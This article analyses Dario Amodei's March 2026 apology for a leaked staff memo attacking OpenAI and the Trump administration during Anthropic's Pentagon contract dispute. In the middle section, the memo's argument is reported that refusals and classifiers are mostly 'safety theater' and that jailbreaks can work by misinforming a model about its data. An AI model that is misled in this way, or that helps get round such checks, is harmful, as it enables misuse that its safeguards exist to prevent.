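# Dario Amodei's March 2026 apology for his leaked memo on the Pentagon dispute

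## The Pentagon dispute and the leaked memo

On 5 March 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the artificial intelligence company Anthropic, publicly apologised for a message he had written to staff six days earlier. The message, which most press reports call a memo, attacked the Trump administration and Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI. The technology news site The Information had published it on 4 March. The memo and the apology came out of a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon), the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025. The two sides disagreed about a contract term and the underlying question of whether a company that sells an AI model to the military may forbid particular uses of it.

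### The contract and the two red lines

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model trained on huge quantities of text. Claude can answer questions, analyse documents and, when a user connects it to other software, carry out tasks with little supervision. US intelligence and defence agencies have used it since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began to use Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through companies that host Anthropic's models on their own platforms. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to bring AI into the department's work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out this history, which neither side disputes. A federal judge issued the order in August, in a lawsuit that Anthropic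 brought after the events described here.

Anthropic's customers agree to a usage policy. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and permitted uses such as analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These two prohibitions are the "red lines" of the dispute. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the department used the model. The Pentagon did not treat the restrictions as a danger at the time. Its own counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

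The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Under such a clause, the law is the only limit. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into any department contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two red lines. From December to early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language about those two limits with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering.

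In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei defended the two lines on different grounds. He objected to mass domestic surveillance partly because of gaps in the law. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable AI system can combine them into a full picture of a person's life, and can do so for a whole population. If that is legal today, Amodei argued, it is because the law has not caught up with the technology. A contract limited to "all lawful uses" would therefore not rule out such surveillance. He did not object to lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work.

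Amodei argued that the leading AI systems of early 2026 were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that select and attack targets without any human involvement. He called partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy, and acknowledged that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical as well. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve the AI systems, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

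Pentagon officials argued that a supplier with a list of forbidden uses has a veto over military operations. Michael later stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Amodei answered that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

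### The ultimatum and the refusal

Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, on Tuesday 24 February. By Heck's account, which the government did not contest, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors to choose from, none of whom had ever raised such concerns. At the end of the meeting he said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February, the department would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other agency. Alternatively, he warned, the government might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

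Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's request on Thursday 26 February, writing in a statement that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to it. He called the two threats contradictory because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other treated its product as essential to it. He also accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the handover.

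Anthropic thereby rejected what the Pentagon had called its "best and final" offer. Fortune (2026) reported on the day of the deadline that the dispute had become personal. Michael called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex". Employees of competing AI companies signed open letters supporting Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared to take its side too. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), he wrote to his staff that Thursday that OpenAI would draw the same lines against mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Amodei soon held this show of support against him.

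Talks continued into Friday. Earlier Pentagon drafts had qualified the department's commitments with phrases such as "as appropriate", which left room for reinterpretation. On Friday morning Anthropic learned that Hegseth's team was ready to make a key concession on this point, according to The Decoder, an AI news site citing The Atlantic. Data on Americans remained an obstacle. Scott, director of surveillance oversight at the privacy group EPIC, cites a New York Times report that the government wanted Anthropic to allow the collection and analysis of "unclassified, commercial bulk data on Americans", such as location and web browsing records.

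### 27 February

At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline ran out, President Trump posted on Truth Social that the "Leftwing nut jobs at Anthropic" had made a "DISASTROUS MISTAKE" in trying to strong-arm the Department of War. He ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon that already relied on it. He wrote that if the company did not help during the phase-out, he would use the full power of the presidency to make it comply, with "major civil and criminal consequences to follow".

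Hegseth posted on X a little over an hour later. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, puts the post at 5:14 p.m., a quarter of an hour after the deadline. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of wanting a veto over the military's operational decisions. He said he was directing the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk. He also went further than Trump, whose order covered the government's own use of Claude. Hegseth declared that, effective immediately, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", and added, "This decision is final". Read literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from any company that sold anything to the armed forces, even for business unrelated to defence.

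Some agencies began to comply within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude.

The same day, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The contract let the department use them for "all lawful purposes", the kind of wording Anthropic had rejected, but OpenAI pointed to other protections. One was a "safety layer" of technical safeguards around the model, and another was a limit on where the software would run. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* describes a post in which Altman wrote that OpenAI's tools would operate only on cloud networks, not on "edge" servers, and committed the company to "human responsibility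 for the use of force". OpenAI revised the contract three days later, but Amodei wrote his memo about the deal as it stood on the Friday.

### What a supply-chain risk designation does

Hegseth invoked a power from a 2010 law, now section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. Congress passed it out of concern that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The statute defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage a national security system, plant an "unwanted function" in it or otherwise tamper with it, at any stage from design to maintenance, in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. The typical case would be a foreign manufacturer that hides a back door in equipment for a command network.

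When the Secretary makes such a finding, he may exclude the supplier from "covered systems". These are sensitive information systems, for example those used for intelligence, for the command of forces or as an integral part of a weapon. The exclusion can also reach technology that a contractor buys to build into such a system. It does not reach equipment that a contractor happens to acquire along the way. The Secretary has to meet several conditions first:

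- He must consult procurement officials, and the department's own regulations add a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence.
- He must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".
- He must notify the relevant committees of Congress and explain the basis for the decision.

The section does not let the Secretary bar a company from supplying other government agencies or order all defence contractors to stop dealing with it. Hegseth's post therefore claimed considerably more than a designation can do. The following Monday, Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) called it "designation as political theater" in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, and by the end of that week Fortune (2026) had reported doubts from several other legal experts. The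 formal papers, a determination dated 3 March and a letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March, were narrower than the post.

Amodei had written on 26 February that the government had "never before applied" this label to an American company. The design of the law explains why. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions describe the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A contractor facing ordinary suspension or debarment has procedural protections before the penalty takes effect. Section 3252 omits them, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reasoned that this was presumably because most hostile adversaries are foreign and have no right to due process. Semafor named China's Huawei as the usual sort of target. Anthropic was based in the United States and held a security clearance from the Pentagon, and its dispute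 with the Pentagon was over contract terms.

The Pentagon issued a second designation under a different statute, 41 USC 4713, and Anthropic received notice of it also on 4 March. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the separate appeal over that decision, calls it "unprecedented" to apply a law against sabotage by hostile actors to an American technology company because of its public statements and negotiating position.

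### The memo

Amodei wrote to his staff on the Friday evening, within a few hours of the two posts and the OpenAI announcement, he recalled in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), the company post containing his apology. The memo was about 1,600 words long and went to more than 2,000 employees, apparently through Slack, according to Goldman (2026) in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*. Amodei regularly wrote long messages like this, and they hardly ever leaked. In *Dario's big leak*, Heath (2026) could find only one earlier case, a note from the summer of 2025 about courting investors in the Middle East. Amodei therefore had some reason to expect the memo to stay inside the company.

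Most of the memo is about OpenAI, but a short passage about the government did the most political damage. In it, Amodei gave his view of why the Pentagon and the administration disliked Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* gives long extracts. The first of the "real reasons" he listed was that "we haven't donated to Trump", while OpenAI and its president, Greg Brockman, "have donated a lot". Brockman and his wife had reportedly given $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, a political fund with no ceiling on donations. Tangermann's *Dario Amodei Says Trump Is Mad* adds that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. The next reason was flattery, in what became the memo's most quoted line: "We haven't given dictator-style praise to Trump (while Sam has)."

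Amodei gave three more reasons: Anthropic had supported AI regulation, against the administration's agenda; it had "told the truth" about policy questions such as the loss of jobs to AI; and it had kept to its red lines "with integrity", whereas, he implied, OpenAI had colluded with the government to produce "safety theater" for the benefit of its employees. He was in effect claiming that the reasons he listed, rather than the disagreement over contract language, were the real cause of Anthropic's trouble.

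Amodei also attacked OpenAI's honesty, calling its messaging about the deal "mendacious" and "an example of who they really are" and using the word "gaslighting". He accused the Department of War of lying too. In the text that the court quotes, he applied the phrase "straight up lies" to "a lot of OpenAI and DoW messaging", though press reports mostly presented it as an attack on Altman.

Altman had told his staff on Thursday that he shared Anthropic's red lines, and on Friday he announced a contract that, in Amodei's reading, undermined them. NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal* reports that Amodei accused him of falsely presenting himself as a peacemaker and dealmaker. Amodei also claimed that Altman wanted to weaken public support for Anthropic to make it easier for the administration to "punish us". He denied that the Pentagon had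 offered Anthropic the terms OpenAI received, and wrote that Anthropic had asked for some of the same things and the Pentagon had said no. He wrote that OpenAI signed and Anthropic did not because OpenAI's leaders "cared about placating employees", while Anthropic "actually cared about preventing abuses", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls OpenAI's Messaging Around Military Deal*, which quotes TechCrunch.

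Amodei based his accusation of theatre on a technical argument, the most detailed part of the memo. OpenAI had accepted a broad contract and was relying on its safety layer to stop abuses. In such a layer, the model itself can refuse a request, or a second program, called a classifier, can screen requests and block the ones that look forbidden. Amodei conceded that these methods "don't have zero efficacy", but estimated that in military use they were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

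Amodei reasoned that a model receives only a request and some data, and that whether the request crosses a red line usually depends on facts in neither. If a model is used to pick out targets in a set of images, the images don't show whether a person will review the result before anyone fires. A table of location records doesn't show whether the people in it are Americans or foreigners, or whether they agreed to hand over the information or a broker sold it, the case he called "data bought in sketchier ways". Refusals are unreliable even where the model has the facts, because users can get around them with jailbreaks, which he wrote were common and often "as easy as just misinforming the model about the data it is analyzing". A classifier lacks the same facts, since it screens the same text.

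The remaining option is to have people check queries. Anthropic already placed engineers with government customers, and OpenAI planned to do the same, but Amodei warned that engineers can look at only a small share of the queries that pass through a system.

To support the charge, he said that Palantir, the data analysis contractor through which Anthropic had been serving US agencies, had offered both AI companies a classifier that would supposedly block certain applications. He inferred from the offer that Palantir saw the problem as "some unhappy employees" who needed something that "placates them or makes what is happening invisible to them". The Decoder, citing a person with knowledge of OpenAI's plans, reports that OpenAI was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon projects.

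Amodei also told his staff that, near the end of the negotiations, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase, about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Government agencies acquire such data when they buy location or browsing records from commercial brokers, the practice he had singled out in his public statement the day before. He wrote that the phrase "exactly matched this scenario we were most worried about" and that Anthropic found the request to delete it "very suspicious". The company refused. According to TechRadar, he also questioned the "all lawful use" wording in OpenAI's deal.

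The second point was about weapons. OpenAI could cite an existing Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, which, as quoted by Bloomberg Government, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Amodei described it as a policy that keeps a human in the loop, and he did not object to its content. But he concluded that it was not "a real constraint", because it was a departmental policy "set during the Biden admin" with no act of Congress behind it, and it "can be changed unilaterally by Pete Hegseth". On both points, the use that Anthropic feared was already legal or could be made legal by one official, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

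Finally, the memo contained insults. Toward the end, Amodei wrote that the "attempted spin/gaslighting" was not working well on the general public or the media, who he said saw Anthropic as "the heroes". He said it was working on some people online, whom he called "Twitter morons" and dismissed as unimportant. But he worried about OpenAI's employees. "Due to selection effects", he wrote, meaning the kind of person who chooses to work there, "they're sort of a gullible bunch", and he thought it important to counter what Altman was telling them.

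The memo stayed private for five days, until The Information broke the story and published the full text on Wednesday 4 March. Amodei wrote the next day that Anthropic had neither leaked it nor told anyone else to. Before the leak, he had kept his temper in public, even when Michael insulted him by name. On the Tuesday evening he had told an investor conference that the company would "try our very best" to settle the dispute. Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, judged on the day of publication that the memo had put a compromise at risk. Peers suggested that Amodei's best hope might be a "full-throated apology", at least for the remark about dictator-style praise.

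| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in public. Altman tells OpenAI's staff that he shares the red lines. |
| 27 February | Trump orders agencies to stop using Claude (3:47 p.m.). Hegseth announces the supply-chain risk designation (5:14 p.m.). OpenAI announces its Pentagon deal. Amodei sends the memo. |
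| 2 March | Michael completes his four-page justification for the designation, by the date in the record of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. OpenAI revises its contract. |
| 3 March | Date on the Pentagon's formal determination. Amodei speaks at the investor conference. |
| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei in the morning that "we are very close here". The Information publishes the memo. Anthropic receives the letter confirming the designation. |
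| 5 March | Amodei apologises in a post on Anthropic's website. |
| 6 March | Fortune reports Michael's reply on X: there is "no active" negotiation with Anthropic. |

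## What the written apology says and leaves standing

Amodei published his post on the evening of Thursday 5 March, roughly 30 hours after the memo became public, by thezvi's count. The apology is the seventh of the post's nine paragraphs. Most of the others concern the supply-chain risk designation, the talks with the Pentagon and Anthropic's offer to keep supplying the military.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, wrote that Amodei had "walked back" the memo. That is true only in a loose sense. Amodei expressed regret for how he had written it and said that it did not represent his considered opinion, but he did not identify any claim in it as false. He apologised but did not retract any claim, which would mean withdrawing it as false or unsupported. Apologies and retractions often go together, but neither requires the other.

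### The six sentences

The apology paragraph has six sentences. In the first, Amodei says he wants to "apologize directly" for "a post internal to the company", meaning the memo. Taken alone, this sentence covers the whole memo but does not say what was wrong with it. He specifies that in the fourth sentence, writing, "I apologize for the tone of the post."

An apology for tone covers sarcasm and insults but not the claims themselves, which a writer can usually make more politely. How much it takes back therefore varies from line to line. "Twitter morons" is almost all tone. The estimate that safeguards like OpenAI's were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" includes a rude phrase, but with a politer one Amodei would still have told his staff that such safeguards mostly do not work.

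In the second sentence, Amodei denies that Anthropic leaked the memo. This denial concerns how the memo got out and doesn't address whether its contents are true. He did not dispute that he wrote the memo or complain that it was quoted selectively. Such a complaint would have been weak because the site had published the full text, as The Information's *TITV Breaking News* (2026) told viewers that day.

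The third sentence is an excuse. A person who offers an excuse accepts that he acted badly and gives a reason to blame him less. Amodei's reason is that he wrote the memo within hours of the three announcements of 27 February, by Trump, Hegseth and OpenAI. The opening of the fourth sentence, "It was a difficult day for the company", is part of the same excuse. The excuse doesn't show whether the memo was accurate, since people write both true and false things when they are angry.

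Haste and anger can explain the memo's insults, but not Amodei's worry about the government buying up data on Americans, which he had already explained in his public statement of 26 February, before any of the three events. As part of his excuse, Amodei also criticizes the OpenAI contract, describing it as one that "even OpenAI later characterized as confusing". Altman himself had been harsher, admitting that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Decoder, which cites the Financial Times.

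The fifth sentence goes furthest: "It does not reflect my careful or considered views." Unlike an apology for tone, this disavows the memo's content. It is still not a retraction, because Amodei doesn't say which parts are wrong, so readers can't tell whether he stands by a particular claim.

Amodei must have meant to disavow only some of the memo, but he did not say which parts. In the disavowal, "it" refers to the entire memo, including positions that he had defended in public the day before he wrote the memo and kept defending in the post, above all the two red lines. He can hardly have meant that his refusal to allow mass surveillance was not a considered view.

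Heath took the memo as evidence of how Amodei "really feels" about OpenAI. That reading and the disavowal can both be true, because a person can sincerely hold an opinion he hasn't thought through. The Information contrasted Amodei's public calm with his manner inside the company. With the disavowal, Amodei in effect asks readers to treat his public manner as the considered one, and the only reason he gives is the date he wrote the memo.

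In the last sentence, Amodei says that he wrote the memo six days earlier and that it is "an out-of-date assessment of the current situation". This implies that circumstances have changed since he wrote it, though he did not say which ones. In a retraction, he would have said that his claims were wrong or unsupported when he made them. "Out of date" leaves open whether the assessment was right at the time, and if anything suggests that it was.

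Amodei disavowed the memo as hasty and used the word "also" to add that events had overtaken it, but the two claims fit together awkwardly. If he wrote it in haste and would not have endorsed it on reflection, it was a poor assessment on the day he sent it. If events had overtaken it, it may have been a good one at the time. Both claims give the reader a reason to attach less weight to the memo without identifying a mistake in it.

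### What becomes of "dictator-style praise"

The memo's most quoted line shows how little the paragraph settles. *Anthropic's Poorly Timed Truth-Telling* (Newcomer, Weber and colleagues, 2026) prints the full sentence containing it. The sentence begins by listing the "real reasons" why the Department of War and the administration "do not like us". Amodei then tells his staff "I absolutely swear to you" that "literally everyone" at the department, at Palantir and among Anthropic's political consultants had assumed the company was only trying to keep its employees happy. Whatever he thought of the sentence six days later, he wanted his staff to believe it when he wrote it.

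The line about praise combines three claims. The first is the factual claim that Altman had praised Trump and Anthropic had not. The second is that this praise was the kind a dictator receives, which insults Altman as a flatterer and Trump as a man who expects flattery. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, summarised the memo as "calling Trump a petty dictator", which is stronger than what Amodei wrote but shows how people understood it. The third is that Anthropic's failure to offer such praise was one of the real reasons for the administration's hostility.

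If Amodei was apologising for the tone of this line, he regretted the word "dictator-style". Without that word, he still claims that Altman has praised the president, that Anthropic has not, and that the administration holds this against the company, which is a serious accusation to make against a government.

The excuse explains why he was angry enough to write the line. But the line was meant to explain the same events, Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement, so mentioning them again in the apology neither supports nor weakens his explanation of them.

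The disavowal about "careful or considered views" allows at least three readings. Amodei may have stopped believing that the lack of praise mattered. He may still have believed it, but with less confidence. Or he may have believed it as firmly as before and concluded that a careful chief executive does not put such things in writing.

The claim that the memo was out of date weakens this line even less. If Altman had praised Trump in the past, that was still true on 5 March. An explanation of why the administration turned on Anthropic in February could be wrong, but it could not have become outdated by March. Only "do not like us" could have gone out of date, if relations had improved in the meantime. The denial of leaking has no bearing on the line.

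Amodei's post never mentions the remark, although Martin Peers, a columnist at The Information, had called for a "full-throated apology" for at least this remark. To retract it, Amodei would have had to write that he was wrong about the cause or had no evidence for it.

Some commentators complained that Amodei had apologised for telling the truth. Newcomer and colleagues called what he said about the administration's motives "obviously true" and faulted only the timing. They argued that chief executives court Trump because they think doing business in the United States requires it, and said that the investor Keith Rabois, a Trump loyalist, had conceded this in an interview with them. This evidence about how executives behave makes Amodei's explanation plausible, but it does not show that the Pentagon acted against Anthropic over a lack of praise for Trump. The two sides also had a real disagreement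 over a contract.

Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* similarly complains that Amodei was "apologizing for the tone of an accurate description of events". Its evidence is that OpenAI later rewrote its contract to deal with many of the problems he had identified. This supports the memo's criticism of the OpenAI deal but has no bearing on why the administration disliked Anthropic.

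Thezvi, who sympathised with Anthropic and called the post "an excellent statement", judged most of the memo to be correct technical explanation, some of it to be supposition that was reasonable when Amodei wrote it, and a few statements to be "ill-considered". Amodei could have sorted his own claims this way. Readers would then have known which of them he still held, but he would also have had to confirm some of the accusations in public, a day after the Pentagon had sanctioned his company.

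### The denial of leaking

Amodei wrote that "Anthropic did not leak this post nor direct anyone else to do so." He was denying that anyone with the authority to act for the company handed over the memo or told another person to. His statement leaves open the possibility that one of the memo's more than 2,000 recipients sent it to a reporter without permission.

He supported the denial by arguing that "it is not in our interest to escalate this situation". The argument is fairly strong as it applies to Anthropic's leadership. The night before the leak, Amodei had told investors that he was trying to calm the dispute, and the memo's publication could only make that harder. Even if the quarrel was good for business, Anthropic did not need to leak an attack on Trump and OpenAI to attract users. Newcomer and colleagues cite Anthropic's Mike Krieger, who said that more than a million people a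 day were signing up for Claude, but Axios' *Scoop* attributes the surge to Amodei's original stand against the Pentagon, which was already public.

The argument does not cover individual employees, whose interests may have differed from the company's. An employee who agreed with the memo, or one who was appalled by it, might have wanted OpenAI's staff to read it.

The leaker's identity does not appear to be public. Heath, who wrote about the leak when it happened, named nobody. Albergotti traced Amodei's candour with his staff to Anthropic's early days, when he shared his thoughts openly on Slack and trusted employees to keep them confidential. Albergotti also wrote that the memo "would no doubt leak" now that every word from Amodei was potential news. But Heath counted only one earlier leak, which suggests that this one was less predictable than Albergotti implied.

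### To whom he apologised

Amodei wrote that he wanted to apologise "directly" but did not say to whom. The paragraph mentions the President, the Secretary of War, the Pentagon and OpenAI only as part of the bad news of 27 February. The post does not name Altman. It also does not mention OpenAI's employees, whom Amodei had called "sort of a gullible bunch" in the memo, or Palantir, which he had accused of selling a way to placate unhappy staff.

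The written apology does not single out any victim or remark, so headline writers inferred what it was for, and they did so differently. The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Apologizes to Administration Over Leaked Memo* presents it as an apology to the government. In the Axios headline, Amodei apologises for a memo "criticizing Trump", and in the Fortune headline, for one that called OpenAI's staff gullible.

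The context suggests that the apology was meant for the administration. The whole post is about the Department of War, and the apology comes between a paragraph that leaves operational decisions to the military and one that promises to keep supplying it. Albergotti read it as "an attempt to placate the White House". If so, the people the memo had attacked at greatest length received the least attention. The apology for tone implicitly covers the word "gullible", but anyone at OpenAI who felt insulted had to infer that.

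Those employees had a fair grievance. Nolan reports that the memo angered several people who had broadly sympathised with Anthropic in the dispute, and that they pointed out that many OpenAI employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's red lines. Altman did not respond to the memo by name, but on the day of the apology he said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. Nolan took this as a veiled reply to the memo's remark about praise.

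### The rest of the post

Amodei concedes nothing about the designation. In the second paragraph he repeats that Anthropic does not consider it legally sound and sees "no choice but to challenge it in court". Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) led with this promise to sue and mentioned the apology only near the end.

Amodei then argues that the designation is narrow. He reads the Pentagon's letter as applying it to a customer's use of Claude only when that use is a direct part of a contract with the Department of War. On this reading, a company that builds aircraft for the Pentagon could not use Claude in that work but could keep using it for everything else. He writes that the designation "doesn't (and can't)" limit business unrelated to such contracts, because section 3252 requires the Secretary to use the least restrictive means of protecting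 the supply chain.

This part of the post was for Anthropic's customers, many of whom had read Hegseth's threat to cut off anyone who did business with the company. Microsoft's lawyers also read the designation narrowly. A spokesperson told Axios that Claude could remain available to all of Microsoft's customers except the Department of War, through products such as GitHub and M365. Even on that reading, the designation seriously hurt Anthropic's military business. Bloomberg reported that it would end Palantir's use of Claude in the Maven Smart System, a digital command platform that US forces were using in their campaign against Iran. The AI policy writer Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes, warned against describing the letter as a retreat. He argued that the Pentagon was using its power under the statute "to the fullest extent", and that the letter looked mild only because Hegseth had threatened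 something far beyond that power.

One sentence in the legal argument recalls the memo: Amodei writes that the statute exists "to protect the government rather than to punish a supplier". In the memo, he had written that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. He had also said something close to this in public, telling CBS News in *Anthropic CEO*, within hours of Hegseth's announcement, that the designation was "retaliatory and punitive". The post does not take that back, but it omits the memo's explanation for the punishment, which was the lack of donations and praise.

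The apology also leaves Anthropic's red lines unchanged. Amodei calls fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance "our two narrow exceptions" and says they have been Anthropic's only concerns. He adds that the exceptions concern broad areas of use, not operational decisions, which belong to the military. He had given the same answer on 26 February to the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations.

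He describes conversations with the Pentagon as productive and says they covered ways to serve the department within the two exceptions, as well as a smooth transition if that proved impossible. Later that night Michael wrote on X that there was no active negotiation. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because Amodei wrote that the two sides "had been having" such conversations over the previous several days and did not claim that they were still going on.

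The most concrete offer in the post is to supply Claude to the Department of War and the national security community "at nominal cost", with continuing help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition to another supplier required and the government permitted. Techdirt found it degrading for a company to offer a steep discount to a department it was about to sue. Amodei had made most of the offer a week earlier, in his statement of 26 February, when he promised a smooth transition and said that the models would remain available "for as long as required". He had not mentioned a price or engineers. Between the two statements, Trump had threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out, so Anthropic had reason to make its cooperation explicit.

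Amodei had already used the post's terms "Department of War" and "warfighters" on 26 February, in the statement refusing the Pentagon's demand. That statement also listed the same military applications of Claude, from intelligence analysis to cyber operations. Whatever one thinks of the language, he did not adopt it in response to the sanction or the leak. The earlier statement therefore does not support Techdirt's further argument that the post's vocabulary was a surrender and that Amodei had gone from principle to flattery in six days.

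Axios obtained a copy of the post, and its report quotes one passage differently from the published text. In Axios's version, Anthropic's most important goal was to make sure that the military and national security experts were not deprived of "the important tools in the middle of war". The published wording is "important tools in the middle of major combat operations", which is also in the long excerpts that Thezvi and Techdirt quoted soon after the post appeared. Axios's quotations from the apology itself match the published text except for punctuation.

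Amodei closes the post by saying that Anthropic and the department share much more than divides them. He had said the same on Tuesday 3 March, the day before the leak, at a Morgan Stanley technology conference in San Francisco. In audio obtained by CBS News, he told investors that Anthropic and the department "have much more in common than we have differences", and that he was still talking to the Pentagon to "de-escalate the situation" and reach "some agreement that works for us and works for them". He also said that Anthropic had never questioned specific military operations and did not see itself as having an operational role, a point he repeated in the post.

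A source told CBS News that Anthropic's executives had also expressed regret to Pentagon officials in the five days after Trump's order. Their regret was about a misunderstanding over the company's role in military action, not about the memo. Amodei was thus already conciliatory in public, and his executives in private, before the memo leaked.

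## Whether the memo was out of date by 5 March

Amodei called the memo "an out-of-date assessment of the current situation" but did not say what had changed. Since 27 February, OpenAI had revised its Pentagon contract, Anthropic had resumed exchanging drafts with the Pentagon, and Claude had climbed Apple's App Store rankings. The memo's remarks on these subjects could have become outdated within six days. Most of its other claims concern past donations, the motives of officials, Altman's honesty on 27 February and the limits of technical safeguards. Any of these claims might be wrong, but they could not have become outdated in that time.

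### When Amodei wrote it

In the post, Amodei says he wrote the memo "within a few hours" of Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the OpenAI deal. Since most of the memo is about the deal, he must have written it after the deal became public that evening. Peers's column in The Information, *Anthropic CEO's Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise*, also says Amodei sent it on the Friday. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #158* (2026) that Amodei had clearly written it "quickly and while on megatilt", a poker player's term for playing badly out of anger. These accounts all seem to rely on Amodei or on The Information's report, so they do little to confirm the date independently. None of them gives the time Slack recorded for the message.

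Amodei told his staff in the memo that "we're #2 in the App Store now!", in a passage that Slashdot reproduces. Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance* reports that Claude reached first place among free apps, ahead of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, after the news of OpenAI's deal. Amodei probably wrote the memo before Claude reached first place. That fits Friday night, but it also fits Saturday, because Engadget does not say which day Claude moved up.

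Amodei's description of public opinion is a little harder to reconcile with a Friday date for the memo. He wrote that people "mostly see OpenAI's deal with the DoW as sketchy or suspicious" and regard Anthropic as "the heroes". If he wrote within hours of the announcement, he was describing one evening's reaction. Events over the following days supported his description. Engadget cites figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower showing that removals of the ChatGPT app jumped by 295 per cent in one day. By 5 March the App Store ranking in the memo was out of date, but it had changed in Anthropic's favour.

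The Friday date also means Amodei judged OpenAI's contract before OpenAI published any of its wording, which it did on Saturday 28 February. He had Altman's announcement and his own experience of negotiating with the Pentagon to go on.

### How OpenAI revised its contract

Reports date the revision to Monday 2 March or Tuesday 3 March, and time zones explain most of the difference. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the new clauses in an update dated 2 March. MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026) logged Altman's announcement on X at 02:39 GMT on 3 March, which was 9:39 p.m. on Monday in Washington. SiliconANGLE (2026) also puts the announcement late on Monday, but the copy of the post in Engadget's article is dated Tuesday.

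It is less clear when the revision took legal effect. According to Awesome Capital's *OpenAI and Pentagon said to boost AI protections* (2026), citing an Axios report, Altman and Michael had worked out the changes, but the two sides had not formally signed them as of Monday. Altman wrote that OpenAI was "going to amend" the deal.

His announcement was a note to staff that he reposted publicly. He said that OpenAI should not have rushed the deal out on the Friday, because the issues were "super complex". He said he had been trying to calm the dispute and avoid "a much worse outcome", but admitted that the result looked opportunistic and sloppy.

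The published wording changed as follows.

| Subject | Text published on 28 February | After the update of 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, "as consistent with" existing legal authorities | The system may not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons or nationals |
| Data bought from brokers | Not mentioned | The ban on deliberate tracking extends to "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
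| Intelligence agencies such as the NSA | Intelligence work allowed if it complies with listed laws and directives | The Pentagon affirms that they will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement |
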